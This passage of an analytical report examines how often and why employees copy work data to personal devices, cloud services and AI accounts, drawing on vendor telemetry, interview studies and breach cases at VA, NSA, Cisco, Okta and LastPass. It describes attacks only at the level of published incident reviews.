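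Other telemetry shows the same trend at higher levels. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which draws on data from almost a hundred contributors, reports that 45% of employees regularly used AI on company devices, up from 15% a year earlier. Of those users, 67% had non-corporate accounts. The previous year's figure was 72%, according to a summary by DomainTools, a security company. In the firm of 1,000, the number of regular AI users with non-corporate accounts would have risen from about 108 to about 300.

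Both companies found that AI use tripled, but Verizon's level is three times Netskope's. They also differ on how quickly staff are moving to their employers' accounts: Netskope found that use of personal accounts fell by 31 percentage points, compared with Verizon's 5. One possible reason is that Netskope's customers have bought a product for controlling cloud services and may be ahead of other employers in providing approved AI tools. The two companies may also define an AI user differently. Verizon says that the contributors to its data on security incidents change from year to year, and a change of contributors could distort its AI figures as well.

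A fall in personal accounts on company devices might also mean people have switched devices. Among Netskope's customer organisations, 28% have real-time controls on personal ChatGPT accounts. An employee who finds her account blocked on her work laptop can use the company's approved tool or type the question on her phone. Either way, she drops out of the count of people using personal accounts. Verizon's figures also cover only company devices, so neither company's telemetry would record what employees paste on their own devices.

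Surveys can cover private devices, although they depend on people's honesty. In WatchGuard's April 2026 survey, 64% of employees admitted using unauthorised AI tools for work, far above Netskope's figure of 15% for monthly use of any AI app. But the 64% would include someone who tried an unapproved chatbot once, on any device, and asked it nothing confidential.

### What people put into AI tools

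The average organisation in Netskope's data had 223 violations of data rules involving AI apps each month, twice as many as a year before. Source code accounted for 42% of them, regulated data for 32% and intellectual property for 16%. Source code made up only 15% of violations in personal cloud apps, probably because programmers paste code into AI tools to find errors and have less reason to put it in a personal Dropbox. Source code was also the most common type of material in Verizon's data, followed by images and structured data.

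These counts are not limited to personal accounts, and a violation means only that data matched a rule. The software may have blocked the upload, so that no copy left. Organisations without rules record no violations, and half of the organisations in Netskope's data have no enforceable data protection policies for AI. When one of them introduces such a policy, its count rises from zero even if nobody has changed what they paste.

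Only about 3% of AI users caused the 223 monthly violations. In the quarter of organisations with the most violations, 13% of AI users caused around 2,100 a month. An average across all staff would therefore be misleading. Much of the activity probably comes from a small group, perhaps programmers, whose ordinary work repeatedly triggers the rules.

Prompts grew faster than violations, from 3,000 to 18,000 a month in the average organisation, so the violation rate fell from roughly 37 to 12 per 1,000 prompts over the period. Netskope attributes the gap mainly to poor detection. That would explain an undercount, but it doesn't by itself explain the falling rate, since detection was presumably no better a year earlier. A simpler possibility is that AI use spread from programmers to people who ask it to polish emails. Growth may also have been fastest in organisations that had no rules. The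 published figures fit all of these explanations.

In Verizon's DLP data, 3.2% of policy violations involving unauthorised AI systems included research and technical documentation. Verizon's breakdown of data types covers 858,440 events, so 3.2% would be about 27,000. Unauthorised AI use was the third most common non-malicious insider action in the DLP data for 2025, and its share was four times as large as the year before.

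### Did the increase of 2020 last?

Digital Guardian's figures stop in April 2020, and Netskope's percentages measure something else, so they can't show whether copying stayed at its new level. The table lists the main commercial measurements, all from companies that sell security products or services.

| Source | Sample | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Guardian | Nearly 200 customers, January to April 2020 | Volume copied to USB devices | Up 123% |
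| Digital Guardian | Same customers, 11 March to 15 April 2020 | Volume uploaded to any cloud service | 336 TB, about 9.3 TB a day |
| Trend Micro | Over 13,000 remote workers, 27 countries, 2020 | Reaching company data from a personal device | 39% |
| Security Magazine, with Code42's data | 185,000 machines, November 2020 | File "exposure events" | 144 million |
| Code42 | 1,209 US managers and security leaders, 2020 | Not stated | Staff "85% more likely" to leak files |
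| HP Wolf Security | 8,443 office workers at home, March 2021 | Reaching work applications from a private computer | 37% |
| HP Wolf Security | Same workers | Saving work documents on a private computer | 5% |
| Netskope | Users at customer organisations, to October 2025 | Uploading any data to a personal cloud app in a month | 31% |
| Netskope | AI users at the same organisations | Using a personal AI account | 47%, down from 78% |
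| Verizon | AI users on company devices, 2025 | Using a non-corporate AI account | 67%, down from 72% |
| WatchGuard | 684 employees of smaller firms, April 2026 | Admitting use of unauthorised AI tools | 64% |

HP's 5% for 2021 and Netskope's 31% for 2025 measure different things, so they don't show that copying has grown sixfold. HP asked people whether they saved work documents on private computers. Netskope recorded whether people sent anything, including their own photographs, from a monitored machine to a personal cloud account. A person could easily do one without the other. Huddle's 43% from 2013 concerns work documents in personal clouds, but even that isn't comparable with Netskope's figure, because it counts everyone who kept files there, while Netskope counts those who uploaded something in a given month.

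Netskope's and Verizon's recent figures on personal accounts don't cover USB drives or home printers, two of the routes that grew in 2020, so they don't show whether the drives people filled in March 2020 are still in use. People certainly still use personal email. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cost of Insider Incidents Surges 20% to Nearly $20m* describes a 2026 survey in which personal webmail, file-sharing sites and unauthorised AI were main causes of the costs of employee negligence.

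## Why do staff copy work to their own devices, and is working from home the cause?

Monitoring software can record that someone copied a file to a USB drive, but not why. Most of what researchers know about motives comes from interviews, in which people usually give practical reasons. The approved way of working takes longer, nobody seems likely to notice a shortcut, and any harm would fall mostly on others.

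Some invented numbers illustrate how these factors combine for the analyst on the evening of her deadline. Waiting for the VPN would take an hour, and downloading the spreadsheet to her own laptop takes a minute. Suppose copying carries a 1 in 100 chance of a reprimand, which she would give up ten hours to avoid. That risk is equivalent to losing six minutes. Suppose there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that the copy leaks and causes damage that takes 3,000 hours to repair. That averages three hours of repair work per copy. If she would do only 1% of it herself, her share is about two minutes. After allowing for both risks, copying saves her around 50 minutes, but it creates an average of about three hours of work for her employer and its customers.

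Few people do this calculation when they are working in the evening, and nobody knows the real probabilities. But the example shows how a conscientious person can make a choice that is sensible for her but bad overall.

### Time lost by the approved route

Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014), in *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, analysed interviews with 118 employees of a large multinational company in Britain and the United States. They use "shadow security" for the measures that security-conscious staff devise when they think they can't follow the official rules. The interviewers asked about the company's security policies and did not press anyone to admit breaking them, but many employees described doing so.

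Forty-seven of the 118 employees described situations in which following the rules slowed their work. One was supposed to use an encrypted USB drive but didn't have one, so moved files on an unencrypted drive and deleted them afterwards. Twelve kept local copies of their working files because of VPN problems. One of these twelve moved large files to a laptop when the network was slow and moved them back at the end of the day. The laptop was probably the company's, in which case the copies never reached personal storage. The analyst downloaded her spreadsheet for the same reason, but to her own machine.

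Thirty-eight of the employees said slow IT support had similar effects. One said a new team member waited about four months for access to the systems he needed and was about to leave by the time he got it. In the meantime, he used his colleagues' logins.

Security tools sometimes blocked the approved route. Fifty-three people said the tools had stopped them from doing their main task, and 43 had turned to unofficial methods in response. One had learned to ask outside contacts to change a file's extension so the company's filter would let it through.

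These counts are best read as minimums, because they cover only what people mentioned in a conversation of about 50 minutes. They can't be turned into rates for the whole company, because the participants were among the first 120 people to answer an invitation in the staff newsletter, and people who volunteer to talk about security may care about it more than their colleagues do. *Comply or die is dead*, a larger study, reached a similar conclusion about motives. It reports that conflict between security and productive work was the main reason for breaking the rules in interviews with 126 employees, and that a survey of 1,256 employees confirmed this.

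Alromaih, Flechais and Chalhoub (2024), in *Beyond the Office Walls*, heard much the same from 20 people who worked remotely, 11 of them full time. One participant's employer restricted printing so tightly that anyone who needed a paper copy had to send the document to a personal email account and print it from there, which left another copy in a private mailbox. The same person complained about a ban on WeTransfer, a consumer service for sending large files, because the approved alternative, SharePoint, took many more steps.

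Another participant was not tempted to look for another device because the company laptop was powerful enough for everything the job required. Nineteen of the employees in the study by Kirlappos and colleagues also said they behaved securely when it took little effort or was already part of a process they had to follow.

Missing features may matter as much as speed. In April 2020 the software company Wrike surveyed 1,002 full-time workers, and 41% said they shared company information through personal apps at least once a week, as CIO Dive reported. Those who used personal apps explained that their employers' tools couldn't do the same things. (Wrike sells tools for managing shared work, so this answer suited it.)

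### The chance of being noticed

Some people behave differently at home because they think nobody is checking. The best-known figures come from Tessian, a company whose software flags suspicious emails. B4 Business' *Over one-third of workers have picked up bad cybersecurity behaviours* (2021) reports that 36% of employees told Tessian they had picked up bad security habits and found workarounds since starting remote work. Thirty percent believed they could get away with riskier behaviour when working remotely, and 39% said their security habits at home differed from those in the office. According to the article, 49% "say the reason for this" is that they don't feel watched by IT.

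The 49% is probably a share of the people who behaved differently at home, because only 39% of all employees reported a difference. If so, about 19% of all employees (49% of 39%) behaved differently because they felt unwatched. The article doesn't give the number of people surveyed. It also doesn't define "bad habit", so the 36% could include people who had reused a password but never copied a file.

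Participants in the study by Alromaih and colleagues also mentioned weak monitoring when asked why someone might use a workaround at home. The researchers worded sensitive questions indirectly so that people could answer without incriminating themselves. This probably made the answers franker, but it also means some participants were guessing at other people's motives.

More monitoring doesn't always lead to more compliance. A software developer in the same study used his employer's VPN only occasionally, partly because it was slow and partly because he believed the company was using it to monitor him. Heavier penalties can also discourage employees from reporting mistakes. More than a quarter of the employees in Tessian's survey had made a mistake that compromised security and told nobody, because they feared disciplinary action or more training. An analyst who expects a reprimand may be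 less likely to download the spreadsheet, but if she does, she is also less likely to ask IT to help remove it.

Employers also find it hard to punish widespread rule-breaking. Kirlappos and colleagues point out that a company would have to discipline an unmanageable number of staff, and that unenforced sanctions don't deter anyone. The analyst therefore sees little chance of a reprimand, however severe the written policy is.

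### Harm that falls on other people

Staff do seem to care what happens to the data. All 118 employees interviewed in the study by Kirlappos and colleagues understood that the information they handled was important and that leaks could have consequences, and 108 said they took active measures to protect it.

Many of them misjudged the risk. The employee with the unencrypted USB drive thought deleting the files afterwards mostly solved the problem, although someone who found the drive could often recover them. One of the remote workers used Dropbox against company policy and considered it secure because it required a login. Both had taken a precaution, but their employers still lost control of a copy.

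People also learn what is acceptable from those around them. Fifty-seven of the 118 employees said they made sense of security messages by discussing them with their manager or colleagues. The three managers among the participants had received no security training. One of the remote workers had begun using WhatsApp for work, despite a rule against it, after colleagues shared documents there. Someone who joins such a team may break the rule without ever consciously deciding to.

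So the analyst's small share of the harm only partly explains why she copies the file. Someone who would gladly spend an hour to prevent a serious leak may still copy it, because she thinks her precaution has already prevented one.

### Missing laptops and missing advice

Workers can weigh an approved route against using their own devices only if that route exists and they know about it. Often one of these isn't true. *Cybersecurity in the Workplace*, by Esteve-González, Dutton and colleagues, reports the results of an online survey run by Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC) in the summer of 2022. Of the 4,335 workers who answered, 55% used only personal devices when they worked from home, 26% used both personal and company devices, and 16% used devices from their employer.

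More than a quarter of these workers lived in Brazil, where 60% used only personal devices. The United States was also heavily represented, but excluding both countries lowers the overall figure only slightly, to 53%.

A shortage of company laptops explains only part of this. In the same survey, 57% of workers said their employer provided a securely configured device, such as a laptop, and 55% used only their own machines at home, so at least 12% were in both groups. Perhaps the employer's device was a desktop computer in the office, or was too slow or too restricted to be worth carrying home.

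Advice was also patchy. Sixty-three percent of the workers said their employer had a policy on working from home, and 57% said it provided security training. Some of the others may have had an employer with a policy they had never seen, which couldn't have influenced what they did. Even staff who have seen a policy may not take much of it in. Six of the 20 remote workers Alromaih and colleagues interviewed found it hard to remember their employer's policies, and one complained of ten pages of legal jargon that amounted to a warning about bad websites.

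### Rival explanations for the rise in 2020

The study by Kirlappos and colleagues, published six years before the lockdowns, already includes almost every motive that remote workers have described since. Working from home therefore can't be the only cause of copying. It may make copying more common, because people at home depend on the VPN and have no office printer or colleague at the next desk.

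Digital Guardian's telemetry showed a steep rise in copying to USB drives and the cloud in March and April 2020, but several other things changed at about the same time. The table lists six possible causes and the pattern we would expect each to leave in detailed copying records if it were important.

| Possible cause | What records of copying should show |
|---|---|
| The home setting | More copying among people who have worked at home for years, for as long as they stay there |
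| The sudden change | A jump when people move, followed by a decline as they settle in |
| Too few company laptops | A rise mainly among staff without one, which ends when the laptop arrives |
| Layoffs and job moves | A rise in the weeks before people leave, including those who work on site |
| The general move to cloud software | Steady growth that began before March 2020, in offices as well as homes |
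| Better detection | A rise that starts when an employer installs or updates its monitoring software |

The move to cloud software is the easiest of these to discount as the main cause. It was gradual, while the rise happened within weeks. Cloud software also gives people less reason to use USB drives, yet the volume copied to them more than doubled.

Wider monitoring could have contributed to the recorded increase in copying. An employer that bought laptops in March 2020 and installed monitoring software on them would have recorded more copying simply because it was monitoring more machines. Digital Guardian did not publish its figures per machine, so nobody outside the company can correct for this.

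Layoffs are also a plausible cause, since people who expect to lose their jobs have a reason to take their work with them. But the published totals don't separate people who were about to leave from people who stayed.

The remaining possible causes are the home setting, the sudden change and the shortage of laptops. They are hard to separate because millions of people faced all three at once in March 2020.

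### People who moved home and people who were already there

The GCSCC survey included people who had worked at home all along, so it offers one way to separate the effects of working at home from the effects of switching to it. It ran from mid-June to early September 2022 and reached 7,330 internet users in 133 countries, according to GCSCC's *Cybersecurity in Remote Work and Working from Home*. Participants reported which of twelve security problems they had experienced before the pandemic, during it and at the time of the survey. The problems ranged from abusive emails and scams to stolen devices.

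Esteve-González and colleagues compared three groups of workers: 1,032 who had worked in an office before the pandemic and at home during it, 651 who had worked at home both before and during it, and 423 who had worked in an office both before and during it.

Before the pandemic, the middle half of each group had experienced between zero and two kinds of problem, with a median of one. During the pandemic, the range rose to between one and three and the median to two for people who switched to working from home. Neither changed for people who had always worked at home or those who stayed in the office. When asked directly, 49% of the people who switched said they had experienced most problems during the pandemic, compared with 35% of those who were already at home and 31% of those who stayed in the office.

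From the beginning, people who had always worked from home did not in general have more kinds of problem than office workers, although by 2022 they were somewhat more likely to report an online scam (22% against 15%). This is evidence against the home setting being the main cause. Dutton and Esteve-Gonzalez suggest in *Working from Home and Cybersecurity* that changing workplaces may be the major trigger, because people develop habits in any workplace. Someone in an office learns how to reach the IT staff and which colleague to ask about a suspicious email. After a move she has to learn this again, and meanwhile she follows safe practices less routinely.

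Results from outside Brazil and the United States fit this idea quite well. The median for people who switched to working from home rose from one to two during the pandemic and had returned to one by the summer of 2022, as it might if they had settled in. But some of them had presumably gone back to the office by then, which could also explain the fall.

The results also call for caution because the sample was not random and the groups had different jobs. For example, scientists, engineers and technology workers made up 16% of those who moved home but 8% of those who stayed in the office. Participants also had to recall events from more than two years earlier, and Dutton and Esteve-Gonzalez acknowledge that people may remember recent events better. Poor memory alone wouldn't explain why only one group reported an increase, but moving home may have given that group a clear date to attach their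 memories to.

People who moved home may also have become better at noticing problems. Sixty-seven percent of them had employers that provided security training, compared with 57% of all workers in the survey. If employers introduced some of that training because of the move, staff would have recognised fraudulent emails they would previously have missed.

The most serious limitation is that none of the twelve problems is copying work files to personal storage, so a worker who did this without incident would have had nothing to report. Most of the problems are things that other people do to the worker, such as sending a virus. The closest to copying files is losing data from a computer or other device, which 9% of those who moved home reported in 2022, compared with 6% in each of the other groups.

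The explanation may still apply to copying. An employee who has just been sent home doesn't yet know that the VPN is faster before eight in the morning, or that IT will lend her a larger monitor if she asks. She may use her own equipment at first and switch to approved solutions later. Or she may keep her workarounds because they have become habits too. In that case, a sudden move to working from home could have a lasting effect.

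One of the remote workers interviewed by Alromaih and colleagues described an effect of working from home that wouldn't fade with time. In theory people at home can reach colleagues through the company's chat, the worker said, but in practice "you're more on your own" and try workarounds you wouldn't try in the office. Alromaih and colleagues found no significant differences between fully remote workers and hybrid workers, who still have regular contact with an office. But with 11 people in one group and 9 in the other, they could have missed all but a very large difference.

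### Employers that were used to remote work

If the sudden change or the shortage of equipment mattered, employers with experience of remote work should have had less trouble in 2020. The GCSCC team's interviews with IT and security experts, held before its survey, give some support to this. In some organisations the sudden move home was linked to more security problems, but measures employers had taken before the pandemic made the move possible. Dutton and Esteve-Gonzalez explain that remote work had been growing for decades, so many organisations already had systems for it and needed to extend them to more people.

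Managers in Denmark gave similar accounts. *A Mixed-method Study on Security and Privacy Practices in Danish Companies* (Dalela, Giallorenzo and colleagues, 2021) draws on 107 survey responses collected between June and November 2020 and interviews with 11 people, mostly in software and other technology-related work. Of those who answered a question about remote work, 38% in large companies and 47% in smaller ones had worked remotely before the pandemic. One senior manager described the lockdown as a matter of scaling up some systems. A security expert thought the pandemic had improved matters, because his company had introduced better remote access sooner than it otherwise would have. Some companies had also made the VPN compulsory or banned personal devices for work.

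Some of the Danish interviewees considered home safer than the office. One worried more about leaving a laptop at work, where cleaners or visitors could tamper with it. This is a reasonable point about physical access, at least for someone who lives alone or with people he trusts. But it has little bearing on copying, because a locked front door doesn't stop a cloud service from uploading the files on a private desktop.

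Few of the survey participants saw remote work as a problem. Of those who answered, 85% found their employer's security and privacy rules for remote work not challenging or mostly not challenging, and only 11% in large companies and 13% in smaller ones had become more concerned because of the pandemic. Dalela and colleagues suspect this shows a lack of awareness, since experts in Denmark and abroad were reporting more attacks at the time. Rules can also be easy to follow because they require little. One developer said companies trust people to take their laptops home and that nobody is "keeping eyes on you".

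That leaves two possible explanations for the Danish results. Experienced companies may have had approved tools that worked, so staff had little reason to copy anything. Or their staff may have been copying files for years without anyone seeing it as a problem. The survey had no questions about copying, so it can't show which explanation is closer to the truth.

### A bank that split its traders

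A stronger test needs records of what people did, made in the same way before and after some of them began working from home. *Work-from-home and the risk of securities misconduct* (Cumming, Firth and colleagues, 2023) uses such records for 162 traders at a large British investment bank from January 2019 to March 2021. The study measured trading misconduct, such as dealing ahead of a client's order, rather than file copying, but the same method could be used to study copying.

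Before March 2020 the bank allowed no trading from home. Distancing rules then forced it to send many traders home, while others stayed in the office. Building-pass records showed who was where, and the bank kept the same rules and detection software throughout. The researchers counted alerts that had already passed two rounds of review, and compared the change among traders who went home with the change among those who stayed. (Economists call this method difference-in-differences.)

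Traders who switched to working from home had 0.94 alerts per 1,000 working days before the lockdown and 0.64 afterwards. Among those who stayed in the office, the rate rose from 2.09 to 2.80. The home group's rate therefore fell by about 1 alert per 1,000 working days relative to the office group's. Cumming and colleagues conclude that working from home reduced misconduct.

But there were only 138 alerts in total, and in the simplest version of the analysis the result is not statistically significant. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. Cumming and colleagues consider that version poorly suited to such rare events and also used models designed for them.

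Before the lockdown, traders who later went home already had fewer than half as many alerts as those who later stayed, even though the bank said it had not considered the risk of misconduct when deciding who went where. During the lockdown, traders in the office had more than four times as many alerts as those at home, and a researcher who looked only at that period might have attributed the whole difference to home working. Comparisons of copying by home and office workers could be wrong for the same reason, in either direction. People whose jobs consist of handling files are more likely to work from home, and they would probably copy more files wherever they worked.

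The result itself doesn't apply to copying work to personal devices. Cumming and colleagues suggest that traders at home had fewer chances to pick up inside information or see colleagues break rules. Neither explanation applies to the analyst with the slow VPN.

Alerts about communications, which include the sharing of secrets, are closer to data leaks than trading alerts are, and they roughly doubled in both groups. *Covid, work-from-home, and securities misconduct*, an earlier version of the study, also reported no difference between home and office in this kind of misconduct. There were only 30 such alerts, and the bank's software couldn't monitor conversations on traders' private phones. Trades pass through the bank's systems wherever the trader is sitting, so the fall in trading alerts at home is less likely to be a failure of detection.

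### How a study could separate the causes

A company whose offices closed on different dates would offer a good test of whether working from home causes copying. Suppose its London office closed on 16 March 2020 and a similar office elsewhere stayed open until mid-April. If the number of files each person sent to personal storage per week rose from four to ten in London and from four to six in the other office, the closure would account for about four of the six extra files in London. The other two would be due to something that affected both offices, such as fear of layoffs or the spread of cloud software.

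To rule out better detection as the cause, the researchers would need to count only machines that had the same monitoring software throughout. They would also need to know when each person received a company laptop, and to analyse separately the people who soon left the company. Because closing an office changes both the setting and people's routines, they would have to follow the London staff for a year or more. If the weekly figure fell from ten to five while people were still at home, that would suggest the sudden change in routine was the cause. If it stayed at ten until they returned to the office and then dropped, the home setting would be the better explanation.

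Hybrid work offers another way to test whether working from home is the cause, because the same person does the same job in both places. Comparing a worker's home days with her office days could mislead, however. If she emails herself a spreadsheet at the office on Thursday to work on at home on Friday, the record shows a copy made on an office day, even though she made it for the day at home. The employer would do better to assign teams at random to one or three home days a week and compare their total copying over several months. Random assignment would also prevent the problem Cumming and colleagues found, that the people who went home already differed from those who stayed.

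Either study would need data from more than company laptops to detect a download like the analyst's. Mail server logs that separate managed from unmanaged devices would record the download, but not her upload to a personal cloud account a moment later. The researchers would have to ask her about the upload.

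## What has happened to work data kept on personal devices and accounts?

Employers usually learn that work data has reached a personal device or account only after something goes wrong. Investigators then trace the copy and sometimes publish what they find. The five cases below come from official or first-hand accounts. In two, a government employee took files home to work on. In the other three, attackers obtained work passwords or keys through an employee's personal account or home computer.

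### The stolen Veterans Affairs hard drive

On 3 May 2006, burglars broke into the Maryland home of a data specialist at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and stole his personal laptop and external hard drive. The laptop held no VA data, but the drive probably held six VA data files, according to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Issues Related to the Loss of VA Information* (2006). The largest file had about 26 million records with veterans' names, dates of birth and degrees of disability. The employee said 19.6 million of these records included Social Security numbers.

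His job gave him access to these databases. At home he used much of the data for what he called his "fascination project". Critics had questioned the reliability of a 2001 survey of veterans, and he wanted to compare the answers with VA's existing data on the respondents. The survey contractor had supplied the Social Security numbers of all 14,000 people in the sample but had reached only about 7,000, so he had to work out who had taken part by matching telephone numbers and looking people up in an online directory. He said he couldn't spare enough time for this at the office.

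The largest file was also useful for an assigned task. A project manager had asked him to help identify veterans exposed to mustard gas, and the file let him match their military service numbers to Social Security numbers.

He had been taking data home since 2003, on CDs, DVDs, floppy disks and later his own flash drive. In 2004 and 2005 he also had a VA laptop with remote access, which his supervisors knew he took home. After returning it in January 2006, he continued with his own laptop and hard drive. He never asked for permission to take the data, and as far as he knew, nobody was aware that he did. Members of the U.S. House of Representatives heard at a hearing that he was not in any formal telework program. VA had no policy against taking such data home or keeping it on a private computer, but his managers told investigators that they would have refused him permission.

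As precautions, he stayed off the internet while the drive was connected and hid it in a different part of the house from the laptop. But he didn't encrypt the files or protect them with a password, so anyone who found the drive could open them.

The employee reported the theft that same evening. The head of the department learned of it 13 days later and veterans 19 days later, largely because none of the managers involved had asked how many records were missing. One senior official rewrote a memo to say that most of the critical data was in a specialised format that few people could open, but the inspector general's staff later displayed and printed some of it without that software. They established the scale of the loss in a single interview with the employee. He couldn't remember whether he had deleted the largest file before the burglary, so they checked his account against the discs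 and flash drive the burglars left behind.

Investigators recovered the drive on 28 June. After forensic tests, they and the FBI were "highly confident" that nobody had accessed the files. The employee had received a cash award for his work five months before the burglary. VA proposed disciplinary action against him, but a federal prosecutor declined to charge him.

At the time, this was the largest data loss by a federal agency. Nobody is known to have misused the data, but for eight weeks it was not known who had millions of people's details.

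### Classified files in a Maryland house

Nghia Hoang Pho was a developer at the National Security Agency (NSA), in a unit that collects intelligence from foreign computer systems. From 2010 to March 2015, he took home Top Secret documents, on paper and in digital form, and kept them in several places around his house (U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Maryland, *Former NSA Employee Sentenced to Over 5 Years in Federal Prison*, 2018).

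Pho told the judge that he took the copies to work from home and improve his chances of promotion, the Associated Press (2018) reported. He also said he had not betrayed the country. Because he faced prison, he had an obvious reason to describe his motives favourably, but prosecutors charged him only with wilfully keeping the material and did not accuse him in their announcement of passing it to anyone.

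The announcement doesn't explain how the digital files left the building. emptywheel's *The Two Legitimacy Problems with the Nghia Pho Sentence* (2018), a blog post critical of the case, points out that a year after the NSA discovered Pho's copies, a translator could still plug a USB drive into a Top Secret computer at the agency's headquarters.

Some of Pho's material was on devices connected to the internet. In a letter to the court, the NSA's director explained that once the government loses control of classified material, it often has to treat the material as compromised because it can't be certain the material is still secret (NSA, 2018). The agency therefore abandoned some intelligence projects, he wrote, and took staff off other work to account for everything Pho had exposed. Neither the letter nor the prosecutors' announcement identifies anyone who obtained the files.

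Much of this cost came from uncertainty. The FBI could examine the VA drive and conclude that the data was probably safe. But for files kept for up to five years on internet-connected devices, an examination that found no sign of theft would have been much harder to trust, especially when the most likely thieves were foreign intelligence services.

Unlike the VA employee, Pho had received training on classified information and had signed numerous non-disclosure agreements. He knew he was not allowed to take the material home, but apparently did so because he wanted to do his job well. The judge sentenced him to 66 months in prison.

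### Work passwords in personal Google accounts

An attacker got into Cisco's systems after taking over an employee's personal Google account, according to Cisco Talos (2022), the network equipment maker's security research group. The employee had saved a work password in the Chrome browser and turned on sync, so Chrome had copied the password to that account.

Besides the password, Cisco required multi-factor authentication (MFA), which in this case meant approving each login on a phone. The attacker sent repeated requests for approval and telephoned the employee for several days, posing as support staff from organisations the employee trusted. Eventually the employee approved a request. The attacker connected to Cisco's VPN, registered new devices for future approvals, and gained administrator rights on a number of systems.

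Cisco learned of a possible break-in on 24 May 2022. It immediately made all employees change their passwords and later removed the attacker. It found that the attacker had taken employees' login data and the non-sensitive contents of one employee's cloud folder. In the following weeks the attacker kept trying to return, mainly by guessing that some people had changed only one character of their old passwords.

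Sixteen months later, a work password was saved to a personal Google account in the same way at Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses. An employee had signed in to Chrome with a personal Google profile on an Okta laptop, and the username and password of a service account (one that belongs to a system rather than a person) were saved in the employee's personal Google account. The service account could view and update customers' support cases. In *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System*, Okta's security chief infers that someone most likely broke into the employee's Google account or a personal device (Bradbury, 2023). Cisco, by contrast, states as a finding that the attacker controlled its employee's Google account.

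Between 28 September and 17 October 2023, the attacker opened files belonging to 134 of Okta's customers. Some were recordings of browser traffic, which customers send to help support staff diagnose faults. These recordings can contain session tokens, which keep a person logged in. The attacker used stolen tokens to take over sessions at five customers.

One of the five, the password manager company 1Password, reported suspicious activity on 29 September, but Okta's investigators at first suspected that 1Password had a virus or had fallen for a fraudulent email. They searched the logs for files opened through support cases, but the attacker had used a separate list of files, which produced a different kind of log entry. Okta found the right entries only after another customer, BeyondTrust, supplied an IP address that the attacker had used. Okta disabled the service account the next day and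 later stopped staff from using personal Google profiles in Chrome on its laptops.

Neither company explains why its employee saved the password, but the most likely reason is that browsers offer to do it. Both companies sell security products, which suggests that technical knowledge alone doesn't stop people from saving passwords this way.

### An engineer's home computer

LastPass, another password manager company, had arranged its systems so that an attacker needed three things to copy and read its customer backup. One was an encryption key, which LastPass kept in encrypted form with its source code. Another was the key to decrypt it, which only four senior employees had, in their work password vaults. The third was an access key for the Amazon storage that held the backup. The ICO's *Penalty Notice LastPass UK Limited* (2025), from Britain's data protection regulator, describes how an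 attacker got all three. (The ICO could not establish whether one attacker or several were responsible.)

In August 2022 an attacker broke into a LastPass software developer's company laptop and copied 14 of about 200 collections of source code, along with an encrypted key. LastPass never found out how the attacker got into the laptop. It was not very worried about the key, because the means of decrypting it were stored elsewhere.

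The attacker got the rest from the home computer of one of the four senior engineers. The computer ran an outdated version of Plex, a program for streaming films and music, with a known security flaw. The attacker used the flaw to install a keylogger, which records what a person types. The engineer used this computer to open a personal and a work LastPass vault. LastPass encouraged staff to link the two, so one master password opened both. The keylogger recorded that password when the engineer typed it, and the attacker used a cookie stolen from a trusted device to get past the multi-factor authentication check.

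*LastPass breach update* (2023), a security researcher's blog post, questioned why an engineer could open such important material from home and whether company rules permitted it. The ICO later established that they did. LastPass required a company laptop and a VPN for access to its internal network, but staff could open their work vaults in a browser on any computer, so the keys to the backup were easier to reach than the network.

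Between 19 August and 22 September the attacker copied the backup. It included the email and internet addresses of 1,631,410 people in Britain, and the names, telephone numbers or home addresses of some of them. It also included the encrypted password vaults of about 1.2 million of them. Amazon's monitoring raised an alert on 15 October, but LastPass's security team did not learn of it until 2 November because of confusion over who should deal with it.

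The ICO fined LastPass's British arm £1,228,283. It accepted that a ban on personal devices would not have ruled out the attack, since the developer's laptop belonged to the company, but found that a ban would have made the attack much less likely. It also said that LastPass should have reviewed its rules on personal devices as remote work increased during and after the pandemic. The ICO did not find that remote work caused the breach, and the engineer could have opened the vault from the same computer at the weekend even while working in an office all week.

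Whether anyone has opened the stolen vaults is disputed. Each customer's vault is protected by a master password that LastPass doesn't store. But someone with a copy of a vault can keep guessing the password for years, and the old password will still open that copy even if the customer changes it later. The ICO saw no evidence that anyone had read the vault contents or that customers had suffered material harm.

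In March 2025 KrebsOnSecurity, a security news site, reported that US federal agents had linked a $150 million cryptocurrency theft to master passwords cracked after the LastPass breach. Security Affairs' *Feds seized $23 million in crypto stolen using keys from LastPass breaches* quotes a more cautious forfeiture complaint, according to which thieves "may have used" keys from a stolen vault.

The two positions are compatible, because the ICO was investigating harm to British customers and the complaint concerns a particular theft in the United States. Thieves could also crack a weak master password without being able to crack millions of strong ones. If the agents are right, outdated streaming software on one engineer's computer contributed to a loss far larger than the fine.

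### Why a password can expose more than a file

A copied file exposes only the data it held when it was copied, while a working password opens whatever the account can reach, including files added later. The VA drive held an enormous amount of data, but a thief who opened it in 2007 would have found only records from 2006 or earlier. Some of the material that Okta's attacker could see may have arrived weeks after the password was saved to the Google account.

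If someone takes over the personal account of the analyst with the slow VPN, and the only work data there is the spreadsheet from her desktop, the intruder gets only that spreadsheet. But if her browser has also synced her work password, and her employer requires no second login check, the intruder can read her work email and open every shared folder she uses. Some of those folders may contain more passwords. At Okta, one password gave an intruder access to session tokens, which in turn gave access to other companies' systems.

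An intruder with the right password also looks like an ordinary user. This partly explains why Okta's investigators took more than two weeks to find the account, even though customers had told them something was wrong.

An employer can at least cancel a stolen password. Okta ended its attacker's access by disabling an account, while VA could do nothing to a hard drive in a burglar's possession. But cancelling a password works only if the attacker can't get the new one. LastPass replaced its Amazon access keys between 16 and 18 August 2022, as a precaution after the first break-in, but the attacker exported the engineer's vault on 20 August. Cancelling a password also doesn't recover files that someone has already used it to copy.

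Whether a leaked password does more harm than a leaked file depends on what the account gives access to, how soon the employer notices, and whether logging in requires a second check. The attacker eventually got past Cisco's second check, but only after days of phone calls, any of which could have prompted the employee to alert the security team.

### Malware on unmanaged machines

The keylogger on the engineer's computer is one kind of password-stealing malware. Much of this malware now consists of "infostealers", programs that collect saved passwords and cookies from a computer and send them to criminals, who often sell them. Verizon examined collections of this stolen data for the 2025 edition of its annual breach report. Of the infected machines whose stolen data included company logins, 46% were unmanaged and held both personal and work passwords. Verizon thought most of these were probably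 either part of a BYOD program or company machines that staff were using against the rules.

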